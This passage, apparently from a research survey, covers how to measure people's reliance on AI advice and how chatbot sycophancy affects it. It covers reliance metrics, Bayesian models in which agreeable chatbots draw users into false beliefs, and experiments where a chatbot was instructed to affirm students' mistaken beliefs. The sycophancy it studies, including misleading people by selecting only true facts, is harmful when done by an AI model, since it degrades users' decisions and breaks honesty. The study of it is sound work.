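They first define the *reliance level*, the probability that the final answer is the model's, given that the model and the user initially disagreed. With two options, this equals the switch fraction, which is 61% in the example. They then compare the user with an imaginary rational decision-maker who knows how reliable the user and the model are, sees each question with both answers, and picks the answer with the higher expected score. A user over-relies if their reliance level is higher than this decision-maker's, and under-relies if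 it is lower.

Four scores are needed to work out what the user lost:

| Score | What it represents | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | always following the user or always following the model, whichever is better | 80 |
| Actual performance | what the pair achieved | 81 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | following the model as often as the real user does, but on the best possible occasions | 87 |
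| Rational benchmark | making the best choice on every question | 92 |

The benchmark of 92 assumes that the questions contain enough information to show who is right in every disagreement, so the decision-maker fails only on the eight questions that both the user and the model got wrong. The figure of 87 also assumes that the decision-maker switches to the model's answer 27 times, as the real user did. If all 27 switches had been to right answers, the user would have kept their own answer in the other 17 disagreements and been right in 12 of them, for a total of 48 + 27 + 12 = 87.

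The difference between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that the pair could gain from combining its two members, which is 12 points here. Guo and colleagues express both kinds of loss as shares of it:

Reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) ÷ (rational benchmark − rational baseline) = (92 − 87) ÷ 12 ≈ 42%

Discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual performance) ÷ (rational benchmark − rational baseline) = (87 − 81) ÷ 12 = 50%

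Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely. This user followed it too rarely, since the ideal decision-maker would have followed it in 32 of the 44 disagreements. Discrimination loss comes from being unable to tell good advice from bad. The remaining 8% is the one point by which the pair beat the model alone.

Both losses depend heavily on how much the questions reveal about who is right. Suppose the user's hunch is the only clue. When the hunch favours the model, the model is right 24 times out of 27. When it favours the user, the user is right 9 times out of 17. Following the hunch is then the best policy, with an expected score of 81. So the same user has lost either 92% of the possible gain or none of it, depending on what the questions reveal. Because of this uncertainty, Guo and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for the benchmark. They use the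 upper bound for their main results and check their conclusions against the lower one.

They reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. The AI was so much better at this that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' own judgements, so the experiment was poorly suited to showing a benefit from working together. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI's help. They did better than either the AI or people alone. They followed the AI more often than they should have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so advising them to trust it less would probably not have helped much.

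### What happens when the model gives way

RAIR, RSR and the reliance level all leave out cases where the user and the model agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the advice matches the user's initial answer, researchers can't tell whether the user relied on it or already held the same view. Leaving these cases out is sensible if the model produces its advice without knowing what the user thinks, as the image and text classifiers in many of these studies do. But a sycophantic chatbot agrees with users when it would otherwise have disagreed, which removes cases that these measures would have counted.

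Suppose the user in the example now tells the model their initial answer, and the model switches to the user's answer in half of all disagreements, whether or not the user is right. The model now repeats the user's mistake on 16 of the 32 questions where only the model had been right, and gives the right answer on 6 of the 12 where only the user had been right. The user still follows good advice and resists bad advice 75% of the time. The pair's score falls to 48 + 6 + 12 + 4.5 = 70.5, averaged over many repetitions.

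| | Model keeps its answer | Model gives way half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the pair gets right | 81 | 70.5 |
| Visible disagreements | 44 | 22 |
| Agreement fraction | 83% | 91.5% |
| Switch fraction and reliance level | 61% | 61% |
| RAIR | 75% | 75% |
| RSR | 75% | 75% |
| Rational baseline | 80 | 70 |
| Rational benchmark | 92 | 76 |
| Reliance loss | 42% | 42% |
| Discrimination loss | 50% | 50% |

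The pair has lost more than ten points, but RAIR and RSR haven't moved. The user now follows 12 right answers out of 16 instead of 24 out of 32, and keeps 4.5 right answers out of 6 instead of 9 out of 12. Reliance loss and discrimination loss don't change either, because the gap between the baseline and the benchmark has halved along with everything else. Comparing the baselines and benchmarks themselves, rather than these percentages, would reveal the damage.

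Two of the older measures do change, but in misleading ways. The agreement fraction rises, which could be mistaken for growing trust in the model. Over-reliance, if it means accepting incorrect advice, rises from 55% of the model's wrong answers to 85%. The user is no more gullible than before, but the model's wrong answers now include 16 that it copied from the user, who accepts all of them.

The example is deliberately simple. A real model might give in to users more readily when it is unsure. The remaining disagreements would then be more clear-cut, and users might handle them better. Users might also take a disagreement more seriously if the model rarely disagrees. These effects could raise or lower RAIR and RSR. But both can also stay the same when sycophancy makes the pair worse, so stable scores are no evidence that the model is harmless.

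### Scoring against the independent answer

One repair is to keep the same formulas but replace the answer the user saw with the model's independent answer. The 44 original disagreements then stay in the calculation even if the model switches to the user's answer before the user sees the disagreement. This repair is derived from the definitions, not taken from a published result.

If *g* is the share of disagreements in which the model gives way, the two repaired measures are:

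Right answers gained from the model = (1 − *g*) × RAIR = 0.5 × 75% = 37.5%

Right answers the user kept = *g* + (1 − *g*) × RSR = 50% + 0.5 × 75% = 87.5%

The user can gain a right answer only if the model still gives it, which now happens half the time. So the pair benefits from 12 of the model's 32 useful answers, or 37.5%, down from 75%. Where the user was right and the model wrong, the user keeps the right answer whenever the model defers, and in three-quarters of the remaining cases. That comes to 10.5 out of 12, or 87.5%, up from 75%. Because of sycophancy, the pair loses 12 right answers that the user would have accepted and keeps 1.5 that the user would have given up when the model disagreed. The net loss is 10.5 points, which equals the fall in the score.

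The repaired measures also distinguish a sycophantic model from one that listens to good reasons. If the model gave way in half of the cases where the user was right, and in no others, the pair would keep 87.5% of the user's right answers and still gain 75% of the model's. The pair's score would rise to 82.5. RAIR and RSR would again stay at 75%, so they do not distinguish this improvement from the damage in the original example.

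The weight of advice needs the same correction. Suppose the model would independently estimate the muffin at 300 calories, but says 220 after hearing the user's guess of 200, and the user settles on 210. The standard formula gives 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, as before. Replacing 220 with the model's independent estimate of 300 gives 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1, meaning the user moved only a tenth of the way toward that estimate.

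When researchers collect the independent answers, the neutral question has to include any relevant fact the user tells the model, such as what a medicine label lists. Otherwise, a justified correction will look like sycophancy. Researchers also need to know how often the model's answers change when nobody expresses an opinion, because a model that answers a question correctly in seven out of ten neutral conversations will sometimes be wrong in the user's conversation without having deferred to anyone. A low rate of right answers gained could come from the model deferring or from the user rejecting its answer, so researchers still have to record what the model told the user.

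*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, by Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann, includes a calculation close to this repair. Some participants answered a question alone and then again with a chatbot's help. Riedl and Weidmann compared the initial answers with the model's answers when tested alone, and found 1,395 cases in which one was right and the other wrong. They then took the share of right initial answers that people kept and added the share of right model answers that people adopted. Someone who pays no attention to which answer is right will score 1 on average, whether they always defer, never defer or toss a coin. The participants scored 1.47, so they could to some extent tell which answer was right.

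In the invented example, this sum falls from 1.5 to 1.25 when the model starts giving way, whereas RAIR and RSR still add up to 1.5. Riedl and Weidmann used the sum to check that people weren't switching indiscriminately, and they did not compare more and less agreeable models. They also counted the model as right on a question if its accuracy passed 50% and wrong otherwise, which ignores variation between runs. But their calculation shows that researchers can score a pair against a model's separate answers with data they already have.

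### Solo ability and collaborative ability

The main purpose of *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* is to separate how well people solve problems alone from how well they solve them with an AI. Average scores don't do this well, because some people get harder questions than others, and someone who does well with an AI might have done just as well without it. Riedl and Weidmann estimate both abilities with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and question difficulty together.

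They use Chang and colleagues' ChatBench data, in which 667 people answered questions alone and then with either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. The model has one equation for each condition:

Alone: log odds of a right answer = θ − β

With the AI: log odds of a right answer = κ − (β + γ)

Here θ is the person's solo ability, κ is their ability with the AI, β is the difficulty of the question for someone working alone, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when the AI is available. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and someone one unit above it has a 73% chance. The boost a person gets from the AI is κ − θ.

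Most people answered only three questions alone, which is too few to measure anyone's ability precisely. The method compensates by pulling uncertain individual estimates towards the group average. Riedl and Weidmann therefore draw conclusions about how abilities vary across the group, not about particular people.

The version with two abilities was clearly better than a version with only one at predicting answers it had not been fitted to. The two abilities were related, but not closely, with a correlation of 0.34. The correlation was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, which gives a better measure of solo ability. Even in this group, at least 38% of the variation in how well people did with the AI was unrelated to how well they did alone.

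The estimated benefits were much larger than the harms. The fitted equations predict that people using GPT-4o would switch from a wrong answer to a right one on 29% of questions and from a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6%. With Llama, the figures are 25% and 12.3%. Nobody observed these changes directly. More than half of the predicted harmful changes with GPT-4o were on questions that it usually answered correctly in separate tests. A model that usually answers a question correctly can therefore still leave a user worse off, although the data don't show whether it deferred to the user, misinterpreted the question or explained its answer badly.

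Riedl and Weidmann also looked for what makes someone good at working with an AI. They had a language model rate each person's messages for signs of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else knows or intends. Such signs included giving the AI background it lacked and asking whether it could be wrong. People with higher ratings did better when working with the AI, but not when working alone. Thinking about what the AI knows may therefore help people use it. But the ratings come from the same messages the AI had to answer, and a clearly written message could improve the answer whatever its author was thinking.

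This method scores final answers, so it does not depend on visible disagreements. A sycophantic model that lowered the pair's accuracy from 81% to 70.5% would lower people's estimated ability to work with it. But κ combines what the person does with how the model responds. Someone who always asks neutral questions might have a high κ with a sycophantic model because they never give it an opinion to agree with. Researchers would have to look at the conversations to find out whether that is the reason.

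### Advice without conversation

Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' data from 1,621 people who answered the LSAT questions or judged whether book or beer reviews were positive or negative. They worked either alone or with an AI that displayed its answer, its confidence and usually an explanation. People could not talk to the AI, and it gave everyone the same answers, so it could not be sycophantic. Any harm from its advice therefore came from how people responded to it.

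| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with the AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Effect of the AI where it was right (points) | +6.3 | +11.3 | +24.7 |
| Effect of the AI where it was wrong (points) | −10.9 | −13.2 | −14.2 |

On average, people with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks. But on each of the 23 questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answer did worse than people who worked alone. A good average can therefore depend on the AI being right most of the time. On a set of questions where it made more mistakes, the same people might have done better without it.

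Riedl and Weidmann compare these results with an ideal pair that accepts the AI's answer whenever it is right and otherwise answers as people do alone. The real pairs achieved 21% to 38% of the ideal pair's improvement over its better member. The lowest figure was for the LSAT questions, which fits Guo and colleagues' finding that people followed the AI on the wrong ones. The LSAT advantage is also uncertain because the test had only 20 questions. When Riedl and Weidmann accounted for how results might vary with other questions, the pairs' estimated lead over the better member ranged from −2.1 to 9.9 points.

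People in ChatBench gained even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, and Riedl and Weidmann attribute this contrast with Bansal and colleagues' data to the conversation. That is plausible, but the two datasets differ in other ways. In Bansal and colleagues' data, everyone who saw the AI's answer to one of the 23 questions saw a wrong answer. In ChatBench, a question counted as unsolvable if the model got it right at most half the time, so some people may have received a right answer. A cleaner test would give people the same AI answers to the same questions and let only some of them reply.

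### When there is no single answer to accept

These measures are easiest to use when the model recommends one answer and the user accepts or rejects it. *REL-A.I.* by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) was an early attempt to study reliance in something more like a conversation. Participants played a trivia game in which they saw a question and the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. They could rely on the AI or look the answer up later. Relying on the AI earned points if it was right and lost points if it was wrong, while looking the answer up earned nothing.

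Zhou and colleagues measure how often people choose to rely on the AI, which is affected by things unrelated to the answer. Starting a reply with a friendly greeting raised reliance by 1.7% on average. People were also less likely to rely on the same moderately confident phrase if the AI usually sounded certain than if it usually sounded unsure. But participants gave no initial answer and never saw the AI's, so we can't tell from the game whether either side gave way to the other.

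Ordinary conversations with chatbots are harder to score because a chatbot may argue for both options, recommend neither, or influence the user over several exchanges. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether someone who accepts a model's argument but rejects its recommendation has relied on it, a case the standard formulas don't cover. They suggest measuring how much of the model's text ends up in the user's work for writing and programming, and tracking how the user's position changes from one message to the next in longer conversations.

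They also propose calling reliance on a model appropriate if it leads to the result the user wanted, and over-reliance if it doesn't. This works for personal decisions with no agreed right answer, but it reintroduces the problem of hindsight. A flu patient who takes two more tablets on a chatbot's advice and happens to come to no harm would count as having relied on it appropriately. Guo and colleagues' approach would count the decision as a mistake because of the risk, but somebody has to estimate that risk, which is rarely possible for a question such as whether to leave a job or forgive a friend.

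## Mathematical models of a user and an agreeable adviser

In the invented example of 100 questions, the user treated the chatbot's answers the same way however often it gave way. Real users may adjust, and how they should adjust depends on what they believe about the chatbot. Three mathematical models from 2026 assume users who reason perfectly from such beliefs. In two of them, a sycophantic chatbot can make the user nearly certain of something false. In the third, users who expect flattery allow for it, and advice brings people with opposite leanings closer together.

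All three assume that users revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow using odds. Someone who is 60% sure of a claim gives it odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. On seeing evidence, they multiply the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true doubles the odds to 3, or 75% confidence. The multiplier depends on how the user thinks the evidence came about.

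### Examples made to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths' model describes the situation in the 2, 4, 6 example, where the user mistakes examples of their own guess for examples of the real rule. The user picks each guess with a probability equal to their confidence in it. An impartial chatbot would ignore the guess and supply examples of the real rule. A sycophantic chatbot might fit its examples to the guess simply because it treats a request for help with a hypothesis as a request for supporting examples.

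Suppose a user who has seen 2, 4, 6 is torn evenly between a narrow rule, "even numbers that go up by 2", and a wide rule, "any three even numbers". The wide rule is correct. Suppose also that one in five examples of the wide rule happens to go up by 2. After one example from the sycophantic chatbot, there are three possibilities:

| User's guess | Example from the chatbot | How often | Belief in the narrow rule afterwards |
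|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Goes up by 2 | 50% | 83% |
| Wide | Goes up by 2 | 10% | 83% |
| Wide | Doesn't go up by 2 | 40% | 0% |

The average belief in the narrow rule is 60% × 83% = 50%, the same as at the start. An impartial chatbot would give an example that goes up by 2 only 20% of the time, so one example would cut the average belief to 17%.

The same thing happens with any set of rules. Write p(h) for the user's confidence in rule h, and p(d | h) for the probability of example d under that rule. After seeing d, the user's confidence in h is:

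p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) ÷ P(d)

Here P(d) is how often the user expects to see d, averaged over all the rules they consider possible. But the chatbot draws its examples from the user's guess, and the user makes each guess as often as they believe it. So P(d) is also how often d really appears. To find the average belief after one example, multiply each result by P(d) and add them up:

Average belief in h = Σ P(d) × p(d | h) × p(h) ÷ P(d) = p(h) × Σ p(d | h) = p(h)

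P(d) cancels, and the probabilities of all possible examples under one rule add up to 1. The real rule doesn't appear in this calculation, which is why the user cannot get closer to it on average. The same argument applies to every later round, so a longer conversation doesn't help.

Someone who guesses the narrow rule and sticks to it gets an example that goes up by 2 every time. Each example multiplies the odds of the narrow rule by 5, so after three examples the odds are 125 to 1, or more than 99%. Someone who guesses the wide rule soon sees an example that rules out the narrow one. In a group that was evenly divided, the average belief therefore stays at 50%, but half the members become sure of each rule, and only those whose first guess was right end up right.

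This chatbot never gives any information about the real rule, which is an extreme assumption. Most chatbots sometimes tell people things they don't want to hear, and a mathematical model must allow for that to show how much sycophancy it takes to mislead someone.

### A hundred rounds with a sycophantic bot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, mix the two kinds of reply. Their simulated user is unsure which of two statements is true, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In the simulation, the first is true. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

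1. The user states an opinion, choosing at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
3. The bot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random, accurately. A sycophantic reply reports whatever most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated, even if the bot has to invent it.
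4. The user updates their belief, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70% as a rough figure for leading chatbots. They take it from SycEval, which counts answers that change after an objection, so the figure is only loosely comparable to π.

A user who trusts the bot assumes that every reply is impartial. Each reply that supports an opinion multiplies the user's odds on that opinion by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. Starting from 50%, one confirming reply raises the user's confidence to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. A contradicting reply cancels a confirming one. When confirmations outnumber contradictions by twelve, the odds are about 130 to 1, or just over 99%.

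Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates, from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. With an impartial bot, a spiral requires an unlucky run of evidence, and its probability is below 0.8% by the standard formula for a random walk. Spirals were significantly more common at every rate from 0.1 upwards than with an impartial bot. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users ended up sure of the falsehood and half sure of the truth, depending on which opinion they stated first.

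Spirals occur because the user's opinion determines the next reply. Sycophantic replies to a user who is already nearly certain of the falsehood always support it, while impartial replies support it 40% of the time. At a sycophancy rate (π) of 0.5, 70% of replies therefore support the falsehood. Once π is above about 0.17, such a user gets more support than contradiction and on average won't recover.

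To test whether invented evidence alone explained the spirals, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic bot at every rate above zero.

### A bot that can only tell the truth

Chandra and colleagues then prevented the bot from inventing anything but still let it choose which of its two pieces of evidence to mention. Trusting users had fewer spirals, but the number still rose with the sycophancy rate, and even at a rate of 0.1 it was significantly higher than with an impartial bot. A bot can therefore mislead people by selecting true facts.

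How much this restriction helps depends on how many facts the bot can choose from. With two facts, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them supports the falsehood. With ten, the chance is over 99%. The simulation's other settings then give the following chances that a reply supports the falsehood when the user is already nearly certain of it:

| | π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
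| Bot can invent evidence | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Bot chooses from two true facts | 40% | 52% | 64% |
| Bot chooses from ten true facts | 40% | 70% | 99% |

Chandra and colleagues used two facts to keep the simulation manageable. On a subject such as vaccines, a chatbot can choose from thousands of true statements, so a rule against saying anything false would probably protect trusting users much less than it does in the simulation.

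### A user who suspects flattery

In another version, the user knows that the bot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often it is. This informed user starts by considering every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. During the conversation, they estimate the rate and the truth together, since replies that keep matching the user's opinions are a sign of sycophancy.

Informed users did much better. At sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5, spirals were still more common than with an impartial bot, but they became rarer from 0.6 upwards, where the sycophancy was easy to notice. A moderately sycophantic bot is more dangerous to these users because it is informative enough to be worth listening to. They learn to ignore a highly sycophantic bot and stay near 50%.

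The danger to informed users is small in absolute terms. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) repeated the simulation with 50 rounds instead of 100. At a sycophancy rate of 0.8, 44.5% of trusting users were at least 99% sure of the falsehood at the end. Among informed users, the figure was below 0.2% at every sycophancy rate. Bayes' rule keeps the risk low for users with a correct picture of the bot, who can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the sycophancy rates they consider possible.

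Informed users were more vulnerable to a bot that told only the truth than to one that could invent evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

Konigsberg also had each user talk for ten rounds to a second person, who took everything the user said at face value. When the user was trusting, this listener's average belief in the truth was 11.4 percentage points lower if a fully sycophantic bot had advised the user than if an impartial bot had. When the user was informed, the difference was still 9.8 points. Konigsberg concludes that informed users protect themselves but pass on almost as much bias as trusting users do.

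However, much of that difference may come from missing information rather than bias. An informed user who recognizes that a bot is fully sycophantic stays near 50% and has nothing to pass on, whereas someone who talked to an impartial bot has usually learned the truth. The informed user may do the listener no more harm than a friend who never consulted a chatbot.

### Advice with a predictable slant

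Conlon and Schwardmann's model starts with two people who lean in opposite directions. Suppose they are each deciding what share of their savings to invest in the stock market, and one leans towards 70% and the other towards 30%. Both consult an adviser who has some evidence about the best share. The adviser wants to report its estimate accurately but also to please the user. In the model, the best compromise is to shift the estimate by a fixed amount in the direction of the user's leaning:

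Message to the higher person = adviser's estimate + slant

Message to the lower person = adviser's estimate − slant

If the estimate is 50% and the slant is 10 points, the first person hears 60% and the second hears 40%. Both know roughly how slanted the advice is, so they undo the slant they expect before combining the message with their own leaning. If *w* is the weight they give to the corrected message, the distance between their choices changes by:

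Change in the gap = *w* × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − initial gap]

With *w* at one half, different slants have these effects:

| Actual slant | Expected slant | Messages | Final choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 70% and 30% | 40 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% and 50% | 60% and 40% | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 60% and 40% | 65% and 35% | 30 |
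| 20 | 10 | 70% and 30% | 65% and 35% | 30 |
| 40 | 10 | 90% and 10% | 75% and 25% | 50 |

Honest advice and advice with a fully expected slant lead to the same choices. If the slant is 10 points more than people expect, their choices still move closer together, but only half as much as with honest advice. In this example, people end up further apart than they would without advice only if the slant exceeds their expectations by more than 20 points, half the initial gap.

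So only unexpected sycophancy distorts choices in this model. But even sycophancy that people expect on average has a cost if its size is unpredictable. The weight on the advice is:

*w* = variance of the user's belief ÷ (variance of the user's belief + variance of the adviser's error + variance of the slant)

If the first two variances are equal and the slant is always the same, *w* is one half. If the slant instead varies as much as the adviser's error, *w* falls to one third. People are right to give less weight to advice whose slant they can't predict, but they then learn less from it.

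### Why the models disagree

The models differ most in what sycophancy does to the evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann's adviser adds the slant to an honest estimate, so anyone who knows the size of the slant can subtract it. In the other two models, a sycophantic reply replaces the evidence or selects from it. If the bot invents every reply, someone who knows this can avoid being misled but still can't learn what the evidence was. Real chatbots probably do some of each. A reply that lists the real arguments on both sides and then sums up too favourably is easier to correct than one that leaves out the opposing arguments.

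The three models are more consistent than they seem about what users need to know, since in each of them a user who assumes there is no sycophancy is misled. Batista and Griffiths' user and Chandra and colleagues' trusting user both make this assumption. If Conlon and Schwardmann's users make it, they are misled by a limited amount because they get only one message. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, each reply changes the opinion that shapes the next reply, so a small early error can grow over 100 rounds.

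The two papers also compare the chatbot with different alternatives and measure different outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann ask whether advice, compared with no advice, moves people closer together on average. Chandra and colleagues ask how often a user becomes almost certain of a falsehood, compared with someone who talked to an impartial bot. A chatbot that gave most people useful information but occasionally drew someone into a false belief could do well on the first comparison and badly on the second.

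### What the models imply for measurement

If the models are right, the same reply can harm a user who expects the chatbot to object to bad ideas but not a user who expects it to agree with everybody. A researcher could tell from the four recorded answers (initial, independent, post-opinion and final) that the two conversations ended differently, but not why.

Researchers could find out why by asking each user, before the conversation, how often they expect the chatbot to agree with someone who is wrong. They could then compare the answer with how often the chatbot does so in separate tests. The difference would be a rough measure of unexpected sycophancy. If the mathematical models are right, this difference should predict harm better than the chatbot's sycophancy score does.

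The models also affect how to interpret experiments that instruct a chatbot to be more sycophantic than usual. Participants are not used to the new version, so much of its sycophancy is unexpected. Such an experiment shows what might happen just after a company made its chatbot more agreeable. The effect could shrink as people adapted, and the pair's results would then improve without any change in the chatbot.

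Adapting may be difficult if the slant differs between topics, as it does in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026). In their model, a company advertises how reliable its chatbot is and wants it to look equally reliable on subjects where it is worse. An adviser with good evidence relies less on what the user already thought, so its answers tend to be bolder. A weaker chatbot can imitate this by exaggerating, which is the opposite of sycophancy. Exaggerating is the company's best policy if users check all answers equally often. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often, the best policy is to move some answers towards what users already believe, because those answers are checked less.

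Cheng and Reshidi find that this kind of sycophancy disappears on topics where the chatbot either knows almost nothing or is nearly as good as advertised. Someone who has learned how much to discount its advice about recipes might therefore discount its advice about tax by the wrong amount. The model is purely theoretical, and there is no direct evidence that companies train chatbots this way. But it gives researchers a reason to record which answers people check, since that could affect both how sycophantic a chatbot becomes and how much harm it does.

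Finally, an average effect can hide rare but serious harm. Suppose a sycophantic chatbot doubled the share of users who became certain of a dangerous falsehood, from 0.5% to 1%. An experiment would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers are more likely to learn about such cases from records of real use.

### From simulated users to real people

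Simulations can show how sycophancy could mislead people, but not how often it does. Chandra and colleagues chose most of their numbers arbitrarily, and they report that other values change the overall rates but not the pattern between conditions. Nobody knows how strongly a typical chatbot reply should move a reasonable person, so we cannot convert twelve net confirmations into a number of real messages.

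Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. They argue that if even perfect reasoners are vulnerable, it should be no surprise that ordinary people are. But the trusting user is ideal only in how it calculates probabilities. It treats every reply as fresh evidence, never asks anyone else and keeps talking for 100 rounds. Someone who reasons less well could be safer. A user who gave each reply half its proper weight would need 23 net confirmations to reach 99% confidence in a falsehood, and one who gave replies full weight but began 95% sure of the truth would need 19. Real people can also end the conversation and consult someone else, such as a pharmacist.

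In other respects, real people may be more vulnerable than the simulated users. Informed users in the models always discount advice they suspect is sycophantic, but Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people noticed a chatbot's flattery and welcomed it. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) reports 300 simulated conversations in which the user had confirmation bias and a tendency to treat the chatbot as a person. Paranoia in either side's messages predicted paranoia in the other side's next message. This is consistent with a feedback loop, but these users were also simulated, and Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were poor substitutes for real ones.

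All three models also leave out the chatbot's memory of the conversation. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, the chatbot supports a user's new opinion as soon as the user changes their mind. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which modelled how delusions develop in conversations between people and chatbots, found that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did more to sustain delusional content than either side's influence on the other. If that is typical, a chatbot may keep supporting a false belief after the user has begun to doubt it, and a test that measures only how it responds to the user's latest opinion would miss this.

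## Experiments on problem solving and decisions

In two experiments, people did much worse with an agreeable chatbot than with more independent help. In a third, people made slightly more accurate decisions with an agreeable chatbot than with no AI at all. These results are compatible, because an agreeable chatbot can be better than no AI and still much worse than more independent help.

### Repairing programs with a chatbot that agrees

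In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two machine-learning programs, one that predicted who has a high income and one that predicted which wines are good. Each program had four planted errors, such as training data with ten times as many people in one group as in the other. Every student repaired one program with a chatbot that agreed with them and the other with a chatbot that corrected them, and had 10 to 15 minutes for each.

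Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A separate copy of the model had a list of the planted errors and common misunderstandings. It noted what each student seemed to have got wrong and passed these notes, but not the list, to the student's chatbot. The agreeing chatbot had instructions to affirm the student's beliefs, even flawed ones, and never to correct them. The correcting chatbot had no extra instructions, but the notes made it more likely than an ordinary chatbot to point out mistakes.

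Bo and colleagues measured each repaired program's F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a program finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. They scaled the scores so that 0% is the broken program and 100% is the program with all the planted errors fixed. Students improved their programs by an average of 49.3% with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeing one, and the 4.8% is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. The difference between the chatbots is very unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain because the study was small. The published test result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 72 percentage points.

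The students asked mistaken questions and acted on the advice about equally often with both chatbots, but over-reliance made up 47.4% of interactions with the agreeing chatbot and 3% of those with the correcting one. A measure that only counted how often students followed the chatbot would have missed this difference. One student asked the agreeing chatbot about a problem the program didn't have, received irrelevant code, and spent several exchanges trying to get it to run. The student said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

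These over-reliance figures are weaker evidence than the program scores. Bo and colleagues counted an interaction as over-reliance when it included a mistaken question, a reply that confirmed the mistake, and a wrong change to the code. The agreeing chatbot was instructed to give the confirming reply, so some of the difference follows from the definition. The figures also depend on people's judgement of the conversations, which the program scores don't, and one of the two people who classified the interactions had run the sessions.

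Students also rated 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Bo and colleagues reversed the sign for the false statements, so that a positive number meant a correct belief, and averaged the results. With other factors held constant, this average was 21.6 points lower after students used the agreeing chatbot, but the effect was smaller for students who often used chatbots. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly.

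These two results can both be true, because a student who moves from −60 to −10 on a statement gains 50 points but still counts as wrong. The correcting chatbot reduced students' confidence in beliefs that started out wrong, while the agreeing chatbot left those beliefs roughly unchanged. Neither had a significant effect on beliefs that were already correct. So the harm from the agreeing chatbot was that students kept their old misconceptions and spent their time acting on them. It does not seem to have given them new ones.

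Bo and colleagues report that 71% of students did not detect the sycophancy. Asked to compare the two chatbots, half of the students said they had seen no difference, and another 21% mentioned only unrelated differences such as formatting. Students rated the chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, even though they thought they had improved their program more with the correcting one. Some blamed themselves for the difference, saying they had asked the agreeing chatbot worse questions.

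A correction did not always help. One student was convinced that a program with only six input features could not be overfitted, meaning fitted so closely to its training data that it does badly on new data. The correcting chatbot said that the program was overfitted, but the student ignored the advice, a clear case of under-reliance, and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability.

The comparison arm in this experiment was unusually good because the correcting chatbot's notes came from a model with access to the solutions, which few chatbots have outside a classroom. The experiment therefore resembles a comparison between two tutors who have seen the answers, one who speaks up and one who must keep quiet. It had no arm with an ordinary chatbot and none without AI, so we can't tell whether the agreeing chatbot left students worse off than working alone.

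Bo and colleagues also encouraged students to start with their own theories about what was wrong. In pilot tests, people who simply asked what was wrong with the code got similar replies from both chatbots. The gap would probably be smaller among people who ask open questions, which suggests that how people usually ask matters as well as the model.

### Looking for a number rule

Batista and Griffiths tested their account of misleading examples on 557 people. Each person saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. A chatbot built on GPT-5.1 then supplied another sequence, and the person guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The real rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a guess that added any other requirement, such as "even numbers that go up by 2", counted as wrong.

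There were five versions of the chatbot:

| Version | Where the new sequences came from | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A fixed list of even numbers, whatever the person guessed | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | Chosen to fit the real rule but break the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
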